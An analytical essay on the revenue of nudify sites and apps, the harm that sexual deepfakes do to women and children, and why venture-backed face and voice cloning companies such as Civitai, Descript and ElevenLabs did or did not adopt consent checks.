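Nudify sites publish no accounts, so outsiders have to estimate their revenue. Mantzarlis and Lakatos (2025) put it at up to $36 million a year in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, written for Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. They based the estimate on a manual review of what 85 websites sold and how, and on data about the sites from several outside platforms.

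The figure of $36 million a year is the top of a range, and a rough check suggests it is high but possible. It equals $3 million a month, or about 187,500 subscriptions at $16. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) reports more than 10 million visits to ten of the leading sites in October 2025. If those ten sites earned all the money, just under 2 percent of visits would have had to end in a purchase. The rate would be lower if the purchases were spread across visits to all 85 sites.

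A much larger number appeared in October 2026, when the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, published *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*. The report identified 135 apps in the two companies' stores, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. The group set up four accounts in the name of a 13-year-old boy, searched the stores for 14 terms and tested the first 15 apps from each search on computer-generated pictures of women who do not exist. The download and revenue figures came from AppMagic, a firm that tracks mobile apps.

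Earlier in the year, the group had published two smaller counts, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* in January and *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* in April.

| Estimate | What it covers | Downloads | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, July 2025 | 85 websites | Not applicable | Up to $36 million a year |
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | 64 apps | 705 million | $117 million since launch |
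| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | Apps found mainly through seven search terms | 483 million | $122 million since launch |
| Tech Transparency Project, October 2026 | 135 apps found through 14 search terms | 5.5 billion | $3.9 billion, no period given |

The total rose to 32 times its April level in six months. Sales cannot have grown that fast, and most of the difference comes from a change in search terms. In April the group used terms such as "nudify", "deepnude" and "face swap". In October it added seven broader ones, including "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator". By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", so the October apps came from the remaining terms. Searching for a photo editor returns popular apps, some of which would edit a photo to undress a woman when prompted.

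The $3.9 billion therefore almost certainly includes all the income of apps that people mostly use for other things. For example, the January report lists an app that makes talking avatars and lip-synced videos, and gives its entire income, $1 million, without separating out what customers paid to undress anyone. The definition was also broad. According to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026), the 135 included apps that could only put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and Apple objected to calling some of the editing apps nudifiers. The group did not specify how many could produce a full nude.

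None of this undermines the group's main finding, that a child's account could easily reach apps capable of this abuse. But the $3.9 billion is the income of companies whose apps can be misused, not the income from misuse. The share that came from customers who wanted to digitally undress somebody is unknown. If it were 1%, misuse would have brought in $39 million.

*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) incorrectly states that Apple and Google themselves made $3.9 billion. The apps took in that amount, and the stores keep up to 30 percent of in-app purchases, so their share would be at most about $1.2 billion.

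Indicator's estimate is the better guide to the trade in sexual deepfakes because it covers sites that sell little else. It leaves out phone apps and private sales, so the whole trade may well be larger. The estimated $36 million, shared among 85 sites, averages about $424,000 each. That is a good income for one or two people with rented computers, but far too little to interest a venture capital fund hoping for a company worth billions. The small sums alone would have discouraged most investors, though they may also have stayed away out of decency or fear of the law.

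### Who bears the harm

The person depicted in a sexual deepfake is usually a woman who neither buys nor sells it. Women were 95 percent of the most frequently depicted people on MrDeepFakes. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found 289 paid requests for deepfakes of women and 31 for deepfakes of men, though most of these were not explicit. Han and colleagues note that deepfake videos also harm the sex workers whose bodies appear in them with someone else's face.

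Children are among the victims. Online Journalism Awards' *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a survey by the child-protection group Thorn in which 6 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 said someone had targeted them with a deepfake nude. It also cites a UNICEF estimate of up to 1.2 million child victims of sexual deepfakes in 11 countries. In a survey of young people in Spain that Mantzarlis and Lakatos mention, one in five said they had been targeted as minors. The surveys differ too much to combine, but all show that the problem reaches well beyond celebrities.

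Victims may suffer trauma, lose work or face blackmail, even if the picture is unconvincing. ISD found that users often wanted to humiliate the woman. They posted the images publicly to hurt her as much as possible, and their motives had more to do with power than with sexual gratification. Buyers with these motives were paying partly to cause harm.

Economists call a cost that falls on somebody outside a transaction an externality. Let $p$ be the price of an image, $c$ the seller's cost of producing it and $h$ the harm to the person depicted, expressed in money. The seller profits whenever

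$$p > c$$

but if the seller had to compensate the victim, the sale would be worth making only when

$$p > c + h$$

Several things kept the seller from having to pay for $h$. The victim had no contract with the seller and often didn't know that the picture existed. If she found it, she might not be able to tell which service had made it, and the service's owner could well be anonymous, like the buyer of DeepNude. She had never been a customer, so she couldn't take her money elsewhere. A consent check would have made her part of the transaction, but the seller would have lost most of the sales.

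Sellers charged so little that the business depended on not paying for the harm the images caused. At 31 cents an image, a seller with no other costs would lose money if it had to pay 32 cents per image for that harm.

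## What did venture investors pay for?

The sellers of sexual deepfakes needed income from their first customers. Venture capital can free a company from that need, but whether investors will accept slow growth depends on how they make their own money.

### Why venture capital favors fast growth

A venture fund usually has about ten years to sell the shares it buys, and it relies on a few successes for nearly all its profit.

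Some invented numbers show what follows from that. A fund of $100 million pays $4 million each for a tenth of 25 companies and wants to triple its money. Fifteen of the companies return nothing, seven return what the fund paid, and two return five times as much. In millions of dollars, those 24 bring in

$$7 \times 4 + 2 \times 20 = 68$$

The last company has to return the other $232 million, which is 58 times what the fund paid for its share. If the fund still owns a tenth, the company must be worth $2.32 billion.

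Nobody knows at the start which company that will be, so the fund wants all of them to aim for it. A company that triples in value over the decade may make its founders comfortable, but it returns only $12 million to this fund. Speed also matters because the fund lasts only ten years. A company that doubles in value every year reaches 58 times its starting value in about six years, while one that grows by half every year needs all ten.

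### When a safeguard pays for itself

A consent check turns some customers away and annoys others, a loss that product designers call friction. Let $R$ be the company's yearly income and $f$ the share of it lost to friction. Let $H$ be the harm that the safeguard would prevent in a year, expressed in money, and $b$ the share of that harm that would otherwise come back to the company as lawsuits, lost contracts or lost suppliers. A company interested only in profit adds the safeguard when

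$$bH > fR$$

The cost of running the check belongs on the right-hand side too, but it is left out here to keep the arithmetic short.

The next numbers are also invented. A face-swapping app earns $2 million a year and would lose 15 percent of that if users had to prove that each face was their own or that its owner had agreed. The check would prevent $1 million of harm, of which the company bears 5 percent:

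$$0.05 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 50{,}000 \quad < \quad 0.15 \times 2{,}000{,}000 = 300{,}000$$

The app leaves out the check, even though it would have prevented $1 million of harm for $300,000 in lost income. A company that makes training videos for large employers, with the same income and potential harm, would add it. Its customers hire willing presenters, so the check costs the company only 2 percent of its income, or $40,000. A scandal would scare off those customers, so the company would bear half the harm, or $500,000. The same fund could own shares in both companies.

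Venture capital tends to increase the right-hand side. If buyers value the app at ten times its yearly income, losing $300,000 of that income lowers the price investors can sell it for by $3 million. A lawsuit that might come after the sale lowers the price much less. Shareholders also cannot lose more than they invested, however much harm the company does. A large company with a known brand has more reason to avoid harm, because it is worth suing and has big customers to lose, but this incentive is weak in the early years, when the product takes shape.

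If this is roughly right, we would expect companies to check for consent where customers already have permission, but not where many customers want to use somebody else's face. We would also expect companies to prefer safeguards that turn few people away.

### The safeguards promised in 2019

About a year after the Reddit face-swapping code appeared, Wilson interviewed founders who wanted to sell related technology (*Startups are racing to commercialize DeepFakes's powerful, internet-breaking AI*). The founders said they had thought about misuse.

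Modulate, founded in 2018, raised $2 million from investors including the founders of Harmonix, the studio behind Guitar Hero. Its software changed a speaker's voice into someone else's. The company planned to license it to games and social networks, where players already paid for costumes and might pay for a voice to match. Game developers would supply the voices, so players could sound like a character but could not copy an ex-partner's voice from a recording. Modulate also put an inaudible watermark in its audio, though co-founder Mike Pappas conceded that a skilled audio engineer might one day be able to remove it. The company's website demonstrated the software with Barack Obama's voice, which Modulate chose because so much of his speech was public, but customers could not use that voice.

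Meo turned video of a person's face into a three-dimensional avatar that copied their expressions. It had raised about $2.5 million, assuming the "$2.5" printed in Wilson's article is missing the word "million". Its intended customers were also game companies. Meo planned to give every avatar a "real score" for how closely it matched the user's face, and a "live score" for how likely it was that the face came from a live camera rather than a recording. Each game would decide whether to display the scores. Misha Leybovich, Meo's founder, hoped to shame other companies into copying the idea, but the scores did not become a standard.

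Leybovich told Wilson that the safeguards were partly self-serving, since abuse would damage the business. That damage is the left-hand side of the inequality. The right-hand side, the business lost by adding safeguards, was small for both companies, because players who wanted to sound like an ogre didn't need software that would imitate real people. The companies' promises are therefore weak evidence of how either would have behaved with customers who did want to copy real people.

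Modulate later turned to ToxMod, a program that monitors voice chat in games for harassment and other abuse. In 2022 the company raised $30 million in a round led by the venture firm Lakestar, fifteen times what investors had first put into changing voices. Activision adopted ToxMod for Call of Duty the following year. Investors had a commercial reason to fund abuse detection, because abusive chat drives players away and game publishers will pay to stop it, whereas people whose faces end up in sexual deepfakes are not a comparable market.

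### Face apps for the public

In December 2020 the Silicon Valley firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.5 million investment in Reface, a Ukrainian app that used a single selfie to put a user's face into short clips from films and music videos. Reface had gained tens of millions of downloads in its first year. Wombo, a Canadian app that animated a photograph so that the person appeared to sing, followed early in 2021. Both were free and sold subscriptions for extras.

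Neither Wombo nor Reface required proof that the person in the photograph had agreed. Much of the fun was in making a friend or a president sing, so a consent check would have driven away a large share of users. Both apps restricted the performance instead. Wombo's users chose from a fixed list of songs, and Reface began with its own library of clips, which contained no pornography. The library prevented the worst misuse and turned away almost no users, so it was the kind of safeguard the inequality favors. It became weaker when Reface began accepting clips from users, because the company then had to moderate the uploads.

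A joke app can gain millions of users one month and lose them the next, and both companies soon branched out. Reface added tools for animating and restyling pictures. Wombo had a second success with Dream, which makes pictures from written descriptions and won Google's award for the best Android app of 2022.

Reface shows that venture money could bring face swapping to a mass audience without steering it toward pornography. Its investors put in $5.5 million, betting that the app would attract a very large number of ordinary users. Advertisers and app stores would have made an openly sexual version hard to grow.

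### Film and advertising

Metaphysic grew out of a series of deepfake videos of Tom Cruise that drew more than 100 million views on TikTok. Chris Umé, who made them, cofounded the company and raised $7.5 million from Winklevoss Capital, the internet celebrity Logan Paul and several venture firms, according to Vice's *It Takes 2 Clicks*. Its early work included projects for Gillette and the Belgian football association. Thomas Graham, its chief executive, told Vice that the company designed all its products to let people control their data and consent to any synthetic version of themselves, although Cruise had not hired anyone to make the original videos.

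Umé credited DeepFaceLab, the free face-swapping program, in his videos and linked to its page. That page directed users to MrDeepFakes, the pornography site and forum, for the main guide. A viewer could therefore get from the fake Tom Cruise to the site in two clicks, which is where Vice's title came from. An early version of the academic paper on DeepFaceLab listed Umé as an author alongside the operator of MrDeepFakes. Metaphysic replied that Umé was not an author and had asked for his name to be removed, and Vice found no evidence that he had made pornography.

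Graham said Metaphysic had by then mostly moved to its own software, but its founder had built his reputation on a free program that volunteers, some of them pornographers, had tested and documented. A consent rule at Metaphysic could cover the company's clients but not the free program. Henry Ajder, Metaphysic's head of policy, whose team had produced the 96 percent figure, called the person behind DeepFaceLab "abhorrent" for linking the project to deepfake pornography sites.

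Metaphysic later made Tom Hanks and Robin Wright look younger in the film *Here* (2024). Brahma, a sister company of the visual effects house DNEG, bought Metaphysic in 2025.

Deep Voodoo belongs to Trey Parker and Matt Stone, the creators of *South Park*. They gathered a team of face-swapping specialists, some of whom had learned with DeepFaceLab. They made the web series *Sassy Justice* and later a Kendrick Lamar video in which his face turns into those of other famous men. In 2022 the company raised $20 million from Connect Ventures, a partnership between the talent agency CAA and the venture firm NEA.

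CAA is an unusual investor because it earns its money from performers, who would leave an agency that let studios copy them without payment. It would therefore bear part of the harm from unauthorized copying, even if the film company did not. Studios also need a contract with an actor before they can use the actor's face in a commercial film, so their suppliers lose little business by requiring consent. The exception is satire such as *Sassy Justice*, which used Donald Trump's face and could not have been made if it had required his permission.

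### Corporate video

Synthesia, founded in London in 2017, sells videos in which a synthetic presenter reads out whatever text the customer types. Employers use them mainly for training. The American investor Mark Cuban and the fund LDV Capital were early backers. In 2019, with David Beckham's participation, the company made him appear to speak nine languages in a campaign against malaria. It raised $90 million in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by the venture firm Accel and joined by the chipmaker Nvidia. In January 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $4 billion.

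The company requires consent from anyone whose face becomes an avatar, and its stock presenters are actors who signed contracts. An employer that wants a safety video in twelve languages does not need the face of someone who refused. The company passed the $2.32 billion that the hypothetical fund needed from its one great success while enforcing the consent rule, so pressure for growth does not by itself rule out a consent check.

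In February 2023 Graphika reported that pro-Chinese propaganda videos from a fictitious broadcaster, "Wolf News", used Synthesia's presenters. The actors had agreed to be copied, but probably not to present propaganda. Synthesia had to invest in moderating scripts as well as checking each face once, when the avatar was created, even though checking every script is much more expensive.

D-ID, an Israeli company founded in the same year, began by altering photographs so that face recognition software could not identify the people in them. By 2021 it was animating faces, and the genealogy company MyHeritage used its technology in Deep Nostalgia, which made old family portraits blink and smile. Most of the people in those portraits were dead and could not consent. MyHeritage left out speech, saying this would prevent deepfakes of living people. D-ID raised $25 million in 2022 in a round led by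 Macquarie Capital, then focused on talking presenters for businesses, and in 2025 bought a German maker of explanatory videos. It kept much of its technical expertise but ended up selling nearly the reverse of its first product, presumably because far more customers wanted talking faces than protection from face recognition.

### Civitai: an investment in users

Civitai is the case hardest to reconcile with the view that investors kept synthetic media respectable. Justin Maier founded it in 2022 as a site for sharing image models. Users could download the models or pay to generate pictures on the site with a virtual currency called Buzz, priced at 1,000 to the dollar.

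According to Wikipedia's *Civitai*, the company had 100,000 registered users in January 2023 and 3 million by that November. TechCrunch's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Civitai, a generative AI content marketplace* (2023) reported that it had raised $5.1 million at a $20 million valuation, which is less than $7 per registered user.

Andreessen Horowitz regularly announces its investments, but it had not announced its investment in Civitai when a reporter asked about it, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn*. The firm did not respond, and Civitai published a press release minutes later. Growth is the obvious reason for the investment. Under the arithmetic above, a company valued at $20 million when investors buy in has to reach about $1.2 billion to return 58 times their money, and few start-ups were adding users fast enough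 for that to be imaginable.

The problem was public by then. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a new Civitai feature that let users offer Buzz for a model or picture they wanted, and found at least one request for a private person with no significant online presence. According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, OctoML, which supplied the computing for Civitai's image generator, stopped working with the company in December 2023 after reports that users were making images that could be child sexual abuse material.

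*Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) lists a platform for deepfake models among 18 of the firm's most notorious investments and argues that many of these companies knowingly broke rules or built products around gaps in them. Because the list covers only the worst cases, it cannot show how the firm usually invests. Still, it is fair to ask what the firm knew about this company, since a visitor could have found the deepfakes using the site's search box.

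### What users asked for and what they paid

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* covers 4,847 paid requests, or bounties, posted between October 15, 2023 and January 30, 2025. The researchers counted a request as explicit if Civitai had rated any of its example pictures R or above. By that measure, 43 percent were explicit, though an R rating can also mean graphic violence. Seventeen percent had a picture in the most extreme category. The share of explicit requests rose over time and passed 50 percent in September 2024.

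Real people were the subject of 323 requests, 289 of them for women. Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, fewer than one might expect from Civitai's reputation. The true number is probably higher. The researchers sorted requests with OpenAI's model, which rejected very explicit pictures, so they had to identify real people in explicit requests by title and description alone. They also recorded only what people asked for, not what they later did with it. Most bounties were for reusable models, and someone who received a harmless-looking model of an actress could use it to make explicit pictures.

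Bounties on Civitai were small, averaging $6.00 for explicit requests and $5.30 for others. They totaled about $27,300 over fifteen months, not counting private payments between users. Civitai's main business was selling Buzz to people who generated pictures on the site. In April 2025, 29,500 users bought Buzz. Assuming each spent $5, they spent $147,500 that month, over five times the recorded value of all the bounties.

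The library of free models was far larger than the trade in requests. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. One of these models depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Most of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that let an existing image model depict a new subject without full retraining. A maker could train one from about 20 pictures in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

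Tips came to about $1,500 for the entire collection, or four cents a model, so they were not why people made the models. One user had uploaded 975 models. As on MrDeepFakes, people supplied the material mostly without pay, and the platform gained the audience.

Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, an image model that anyone could download and adapt. By December, 44 percent of the new Flux LoRAs on Civitai were of real people. Andreessen Horowitz had also led the first investment in Black Forest Labs, so it had money in both the model and the site where people shared versions of it adapted to depict particular women.

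Hawkins and colleagues also compared Civitai with Hugging Face, a much larger library of AI models that has venture investors of its own. In a sample of fairly popular image models from both sites, they labeled each model by hand:

| | Image models in the sample | Models of real people | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 5,158 | 197 | 3.8% |
| Civitai | 10,191 | 1,884 | 18.5% |

About 96 percent of the real people were women. The researchers selected models somewhat differently on each site, but not differently enough to explain a fivefold gap. Hugging Face and Civitai both depended on investors who wanted growth, so venture capital alone cannot explain the gap either. The sites also had different rules and audiences. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people shown. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its pages but allowed models that could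 produce them. Hugging Face mainly serves programmers and researchers, unlike Civitai.

Civitai could enforce a rule when it chose to. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed for child sexual abuse material, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models for realistic pictures of minors. It made less effort to police adult deepfakes. Some requests for real people carried a notice that only non-sexual pictures were allowed and that the person could ask for removal. The notice appeared on 86 percent of the non-explicit requests but only 58 percent of the explicit ones, where it mattered most. In August 2024 Civitai banned all requests for real people, but such requests kept appearing.

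### The card companies' ultimatum

Payment firms changed Civitai's policy faster than criticism had. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* had reported that Stripe, a large payment company that refuses adult businesses, was handling payments for Civitai. Civitai (2025) later told its users that payment processors had demanded in January 2025 that it remove all adult content or lose card payments. The processors may have described the demand differently.

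Civitai offered less than the payment processors asked. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes new bans on several kinds of extreme content, along with rules that stopped users from earning money with the likenesses of real people and made such content harder to find. The processor left anyway, a day early, after Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) had told users to stock up on Buzz.

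That same week, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) went further and announced the removal of every model and image of a real person, even innocent ones, as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

These events make it possible to put rough real figures into the inequality. In the sample from Hawkins and colleagues, models of real people accounted for about 12 percent of Civitai's downloads:

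$$\frac{759{,}049 + 721{,}705}{8{,}976{,}676 + 3{,}437{,}262} \approx 0.12$$

Downloads are free, so this is only a guide to the income at stake. That income has to be weighed against the loss of card payments. The number of users buying Buzz fell 53 percent, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, although some may have left because of the new bans. Civitai kept the models for more than two years, while the harm to the women in them cost it little money, and removed them within a week when keeping them put more than half of its paying customers at risk.

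Civitai refused to ban all adult content, which made up nearly half of the bounties. A ban might have cost the company about as much as losing card payments. In October 2025 it avoided the choice by opening a second site without adult content, where customers could pay by card through Stripe. Users could no longer spend the free version of Buzz on adult pictures anywhere. A month later, Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) called its moderation system "a competitive advantage, not just a cost center", because the ability to add new rules within hours had reassured its payment partners.

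The ban helped Civitai's standing with payment processors more than it helped the women depicted. Users had saved copies of the models, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face, despite that site's stricter rule. Civitai's adult content moved too, and since April 2026 it has been on a separate site that accepts only cryptocurrency, according to *Civitai alternative*, a comparison page from its competitor Sogni.

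## Why did some voice-cloning companies check consent and others not?

Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that backed Civitai, also invested in two companies that sold voice clones. Descript let customers clone only their own voices when it introduced the feature in 2019. ElevenLabs let customers upload a recording of anyone when it launched in January 2023, a few months before the firm invested. Because the two companies shared an investor, the difference must come mainly from other causes, most likely whose voices customers wanted and how much recorded speech the software needed.

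### Lyrebird's argument for public release

Descript got its consent check from Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up that three PhD students founded in 2017. Their software could copy a voice from one minute of speech. They introduced it with a fake conversation between Donald Trump, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, and planned to sell it to developers, according to Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*. Y Combinator, which makes small early investments in start-ups, put in $120,000. *Descript Acquires Lyrebird and Lands $15 Million in Funding* gives Lyrebird's valuation as $1.71 million, which would make Y Combinator's share about 7 percent.

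Lyrebird warned on its website's ethics page that cloned voices could mislead diplomats and help criminals commit fraud. It then argued that making the technology available to anyone would "ensure that there will be no such risks" (quoted in Neowin's *Lyrebird is launching an API to copy anyone's voice*).

The reasoning seems to be that a fake recording does damage because listeners trust recordings, so if everyone knows that software can copy a voice, they will trust recordings less and fakes will do less damage. An unstated assumption is that somebody would have released such software anyway, so holding it back would only have left the public unprepared.

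Lyrebird didn't need to release anything to tell people about voice cloning, because the fake conversation had already made the news while the product was still in development. People who have never heard of cloning are surely easier to fool, but knowing about it doesn't tell a listener which recordings are fake. In February 2023, almost six years later, a doctored video made President Biden appear to attack transgender people. Lajka (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* that most Twitter users thought he was unlikely to have said it, but others seemed to believe it. Those who doubted the clip were judging the words more than the sound.

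Some fakes also do harm when nobody believes them. An actress whose cloned voice reads out Nazi propaganda has reason to object even if every listener knows it is a joke. And if people learn to distrust recordings, they will distrust genuine ones too, as Lyrebird acknowledged on its own page.

Lyrebird was more careful in practice than its argument suggested. Its public demonstration asked visitors to read phrases aloud and then gave them a copy of their own voice. This was a good way to show people what the technology could do without helping anyone impersonate somebody else.

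### The random-sentence check

To create a voice in Descript, the customer had to read randomly generated sentences aloud. An impostor might have hours of the victim's speech, but probably no recording of the victim reading those sentences.

Some invented numbers show how strong this is. Suppose the program picks ten sentences, each at random from a list of 1,000, and the impostor somehow has recordings of the victim saying 100 of them. The chance that the recordings cover all ten is

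$$\left(\frac{100}{1{,}000}\right)^{10} = 10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. But this assumes that the impostor has only recordings. If another company's software will clone the victim from those recordings, it can produce any sentence on demand, and the chance of success becomes high. The check therefore protects people much better when other companies have one too.

Descript, a company started by Groupon founder Andrew Mason, made an editing program for podcasters. The program turned a recording into text, and when the user deleted a word from the text, it cut that word from the audio. Lyrebird's technology let users add words as well, so a podcaster who had given the wrong date could type the right one. Descript (2019) announced on September 18 that the companies had merged, that Andreessen Horowitz and Redpoint had led a $15 million investment, and that a limited group could try the new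 feature, called Overdub.

The consent check was a small burden for Descript. Podcasters correcting their own mistakes want their own voices, and the software needed fresh recordings to train on, so the random sentences users read aloud served as both training material and proof of consent. Descript presumably lost some producers who wanted to correct a guest, but cloning was one feature of a ten-dollar-a-month editing program, and the company could grow without letting users clone other people's voices.

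A spoken check does exclude people who have already lost their speech, though they have a very good reason to clone a voice. Roger Ebert, for example, could not have passed it, because he had lost his speech before he asked for a synthetic voice. A company needs another route for such customers, probably a staff member who reviews each request.

### The ElevenLabs launch

Piotr Dabkowski, a former Google engineer, and Mati Staniszewski, who had worked at the data company Palantir, founded ElevenLabs in 2022. They grew up in Poland, where one monotone narrator often reads every part in a foreign film, and they wanted software that could dub films in the actors' own voices. Their customers would therefore often need to clone the voice of someone who wasn't using the software, even if that person had consented.

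The launch went wrong within a week:

- Monday, January 23, 2023: ElevenLabs (2023) announced a $2 million investment led by the Czech firm Credo Ventures and opened a public test version. The announcement advertised cloning from as little as five seconds of speech and did not mention safeguards.
- Sunday, January 29: Users of 4chan posted celebrity voices making racist and violent remarks. In one clip, a voice like Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*.
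- Monday, January 30: Joseph Cox reported the clips in Motherboard. ElevenLabs tweeted about a "crazy weekend", said it could trace any clip to a user, and asked the public for ideas.
- Tuesday, January 31: The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023) described the software as still free and unrestricted. Its reporters had made a clone of Biden's voice announce an invasion of Russia.
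- Wednesday, February 1: The Verge updated its story with the news that ElevenLabs would stop free users from creating custom voices.

The Verge thought that general access had opened only that weekend, in which case the abuse took a day or two to appear.

ElevenLabs had early testers, including YouTube creators, publishers and developers, who used the software for their own work. This was a good way to find out whether a voice sounded natural, but the announcement does not suggest that anyone had tried to misuse the software. An afternoon of deliberate attempts at misuse would probably have revealed the problem.

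ElevenLabs had suggested three options on Twitter, which Tech.eu reproduces. It could ask for payment details or full identification, require users to record a prompted text, or withdraw the cloning tool and approve each request by hand. The second option was essentially Lyrebird's check. ElevenLabs chose payment. Futurism's *Series of Un4Chanate Events* called manual approval the safest option and, at least in the short term, the least lucrative.

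In TechTarget's *ElevenLabs and the risks of voice-generating AI*, Staniszewski argued against relying on prompted text because computer-generated speech could defeat such a check, a problem he expected to get worse. He was right about the weakness, but an impostor can pass a payment requirement with any recording and a bank card. At the time, ElevenLabs asked for the voice owner's written permission only for its professional cloning service.

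### What a paywall does

In PC Gamer's *AI company promises changes after 'voice cloning' tool used*, ElevenLabs admitted that a paywall "won't always prevent abuse" but said it would make users less anonymous and more likely to think twice. Both effects are plausible. A troll who wants to amuse strangers may not be willing to pay five dollars or provide a bank card. But the price is unlikely to deter a fraudster hoping to steal thousands of dollars, who may also have a stolen card.

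A payment record also helps a company find a user who has already caused harm. When someone cloned Biden's voice for robocalls to voters in January 2024, ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the clone, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). By then the calls had gone out. A consent check happens before any harm and establishes whether the person whose voice the customer wants has agreed, which a paywall does not do.

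The paywall also makes money for the company. In the inequality $bH > fR$, a safeguard that brings in more income than it drives away has a negative $f$, so the company gains from adding it even if it bears none of the harm ($b = 0$). It is unsurprising that a start-up chose this safeguard first.

Users who didn't want to pay could use other tools. Lajka's colleagues at the Associated Press used a free online model to imitate Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. Still, the 4chan users had flocked to ElevenLabs, probably because it was easy to use and sounded good. Making ElevenLabs slightly less convenient may have prevented a fair amount of casual abuse, though free code limited the effect.

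### Growth after the scandal

Investors funded ElevenLabs despite the abuse. On June 20, 2023, the company announced that it had raised $19 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the individual investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, and several smaller backers. By then it had more than a million registered users.

| Date | Investment or sale | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, announced January 2023 | $2 million | $9 million |
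| June 2023 | $19 million | About $100 million |
| January 2024 | $80 million | $1.1 billion |
| September 2026 | $300 million of employees' shares | $22 billion |
| November 2026 | Early talks about a new round | $33 billion |

The early figures come from the company and from *Another AI unicorn?* (Confino, 2024). The September valuation that ElevenLabs (2026) announced is about 2,400 times the first one. Later share issues will have diluted the first investors' stakes, but those investors have still done very well. *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts annual recurring revenue at $700 million, up from $600 million in September.

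*Investing in ElevenLabs* (Li, Kim and Moore, 2023) explained why Andreessen Horowitz had invested in the company. It praised the realistic voices, the million users and the ability to clone one's own voice from a 30-second clip, but did not mention the January fakes. The firm may have asked about them in private, and it took a board seat from which it could press for a consent check. The fakes might even have helped the company by showing how good its voices were.

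The same firm had funded Descript when its product already had a consent check. I see no sign that the firm insisted on a check or objected to one in either case.

### Farid's criticism and the company's reply

Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized ElevenLabs from the start. In *ElevenLabs Is Building an Army of Voice Clones* (Warzel, The Atlantic, 2024), he called its safeguards "half-assed" because the company had added them only after people misused the tool. He thought ElevenLabs had been reckless and could have released the technology much more safely, though he said this would have been "less effective for them".

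Staniszewski told Warzel that preventing abuse was "a cat-and-mouse game" and that ElevenLabs had to be quick. He also wanted to "brace the general public" for the technology, which is similar to Lyrebird's 2017 argument. He said the company had only two or three years to get ahead of the big companies. He was talking about research, not consent checks, but with that deadline any delay would hurt the company. Meta and OpenAI were withholding their voice tools, and could do so because neither depended on selling voices.

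Farid's point about timing seems right to me. The prompted-text idea was years old, and ElevenLabs listed it within a day of the first reports, so the company could have considered it before the launch. His broader view, that voice cloning does more harm than good, is much harder to establish, because it requires weighing fraud and humiliation against restored speech, cheaper audiobooks and films in more languages, and nobody has good figures for either side.

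### Two rules inside one company

ElevenLabs has since added many safeguards. The company says it tries to misuse each model before releasing it, vets customers, and blocks the voices of celebrities and other high-risk people. Software and human moderators also look for forbidden content. *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google's SynthID* (Sood, 2026) reported that the company adopted SynthID, Google's hidden watermark, in 2026. A watermark can help show that a clip is synthetic, but it doesn't show whether the speaker agreed to it.

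ElevenLabs also began to check consent, but only for some clones. Warzel paid $22, uploaded a few hours of his own recordings and had to speak several phrases within a short time to show the voice was his. The company describes this test as part of its high-fidelity cloning tool. For its quick tool, customers ticked a box saying they had permission.

This comparison is more useful than the one between Descript and ElevenLabs, because both tools had the same owner, investors and staff. Customers of the high-fidelity tool expected to supply a lot of audio and wait hours for the result, so the consent test's few spoken phrases added little work. People chose the quick tool because they could upload a short clip and start at once, and for them the test might have taken longer than everything else. Better technology had thus made checking consent relatively more burdensome, by turning it from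 part of the recording session into an extra step.

The Biden clone that The Verge made in January 2023 took only seconds and was convincing enough to worry people. This weakens an otherwise reasonable argument ElevenLabs could make, that more faithful copies are more dangerous and need more protection.

### Testing the safeguards

Two outside organizations tested these products. In May 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate chose six of the most popular tools by web traffic for its report *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024). It tried to make each tool produce five false statements in the voice of each of eight politicians, 240 recordings in all. It counted every convincing clip as a failure, and the tools produced 193 of them.

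Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* on March 10, 2025. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, using six companies' products. The study concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning.

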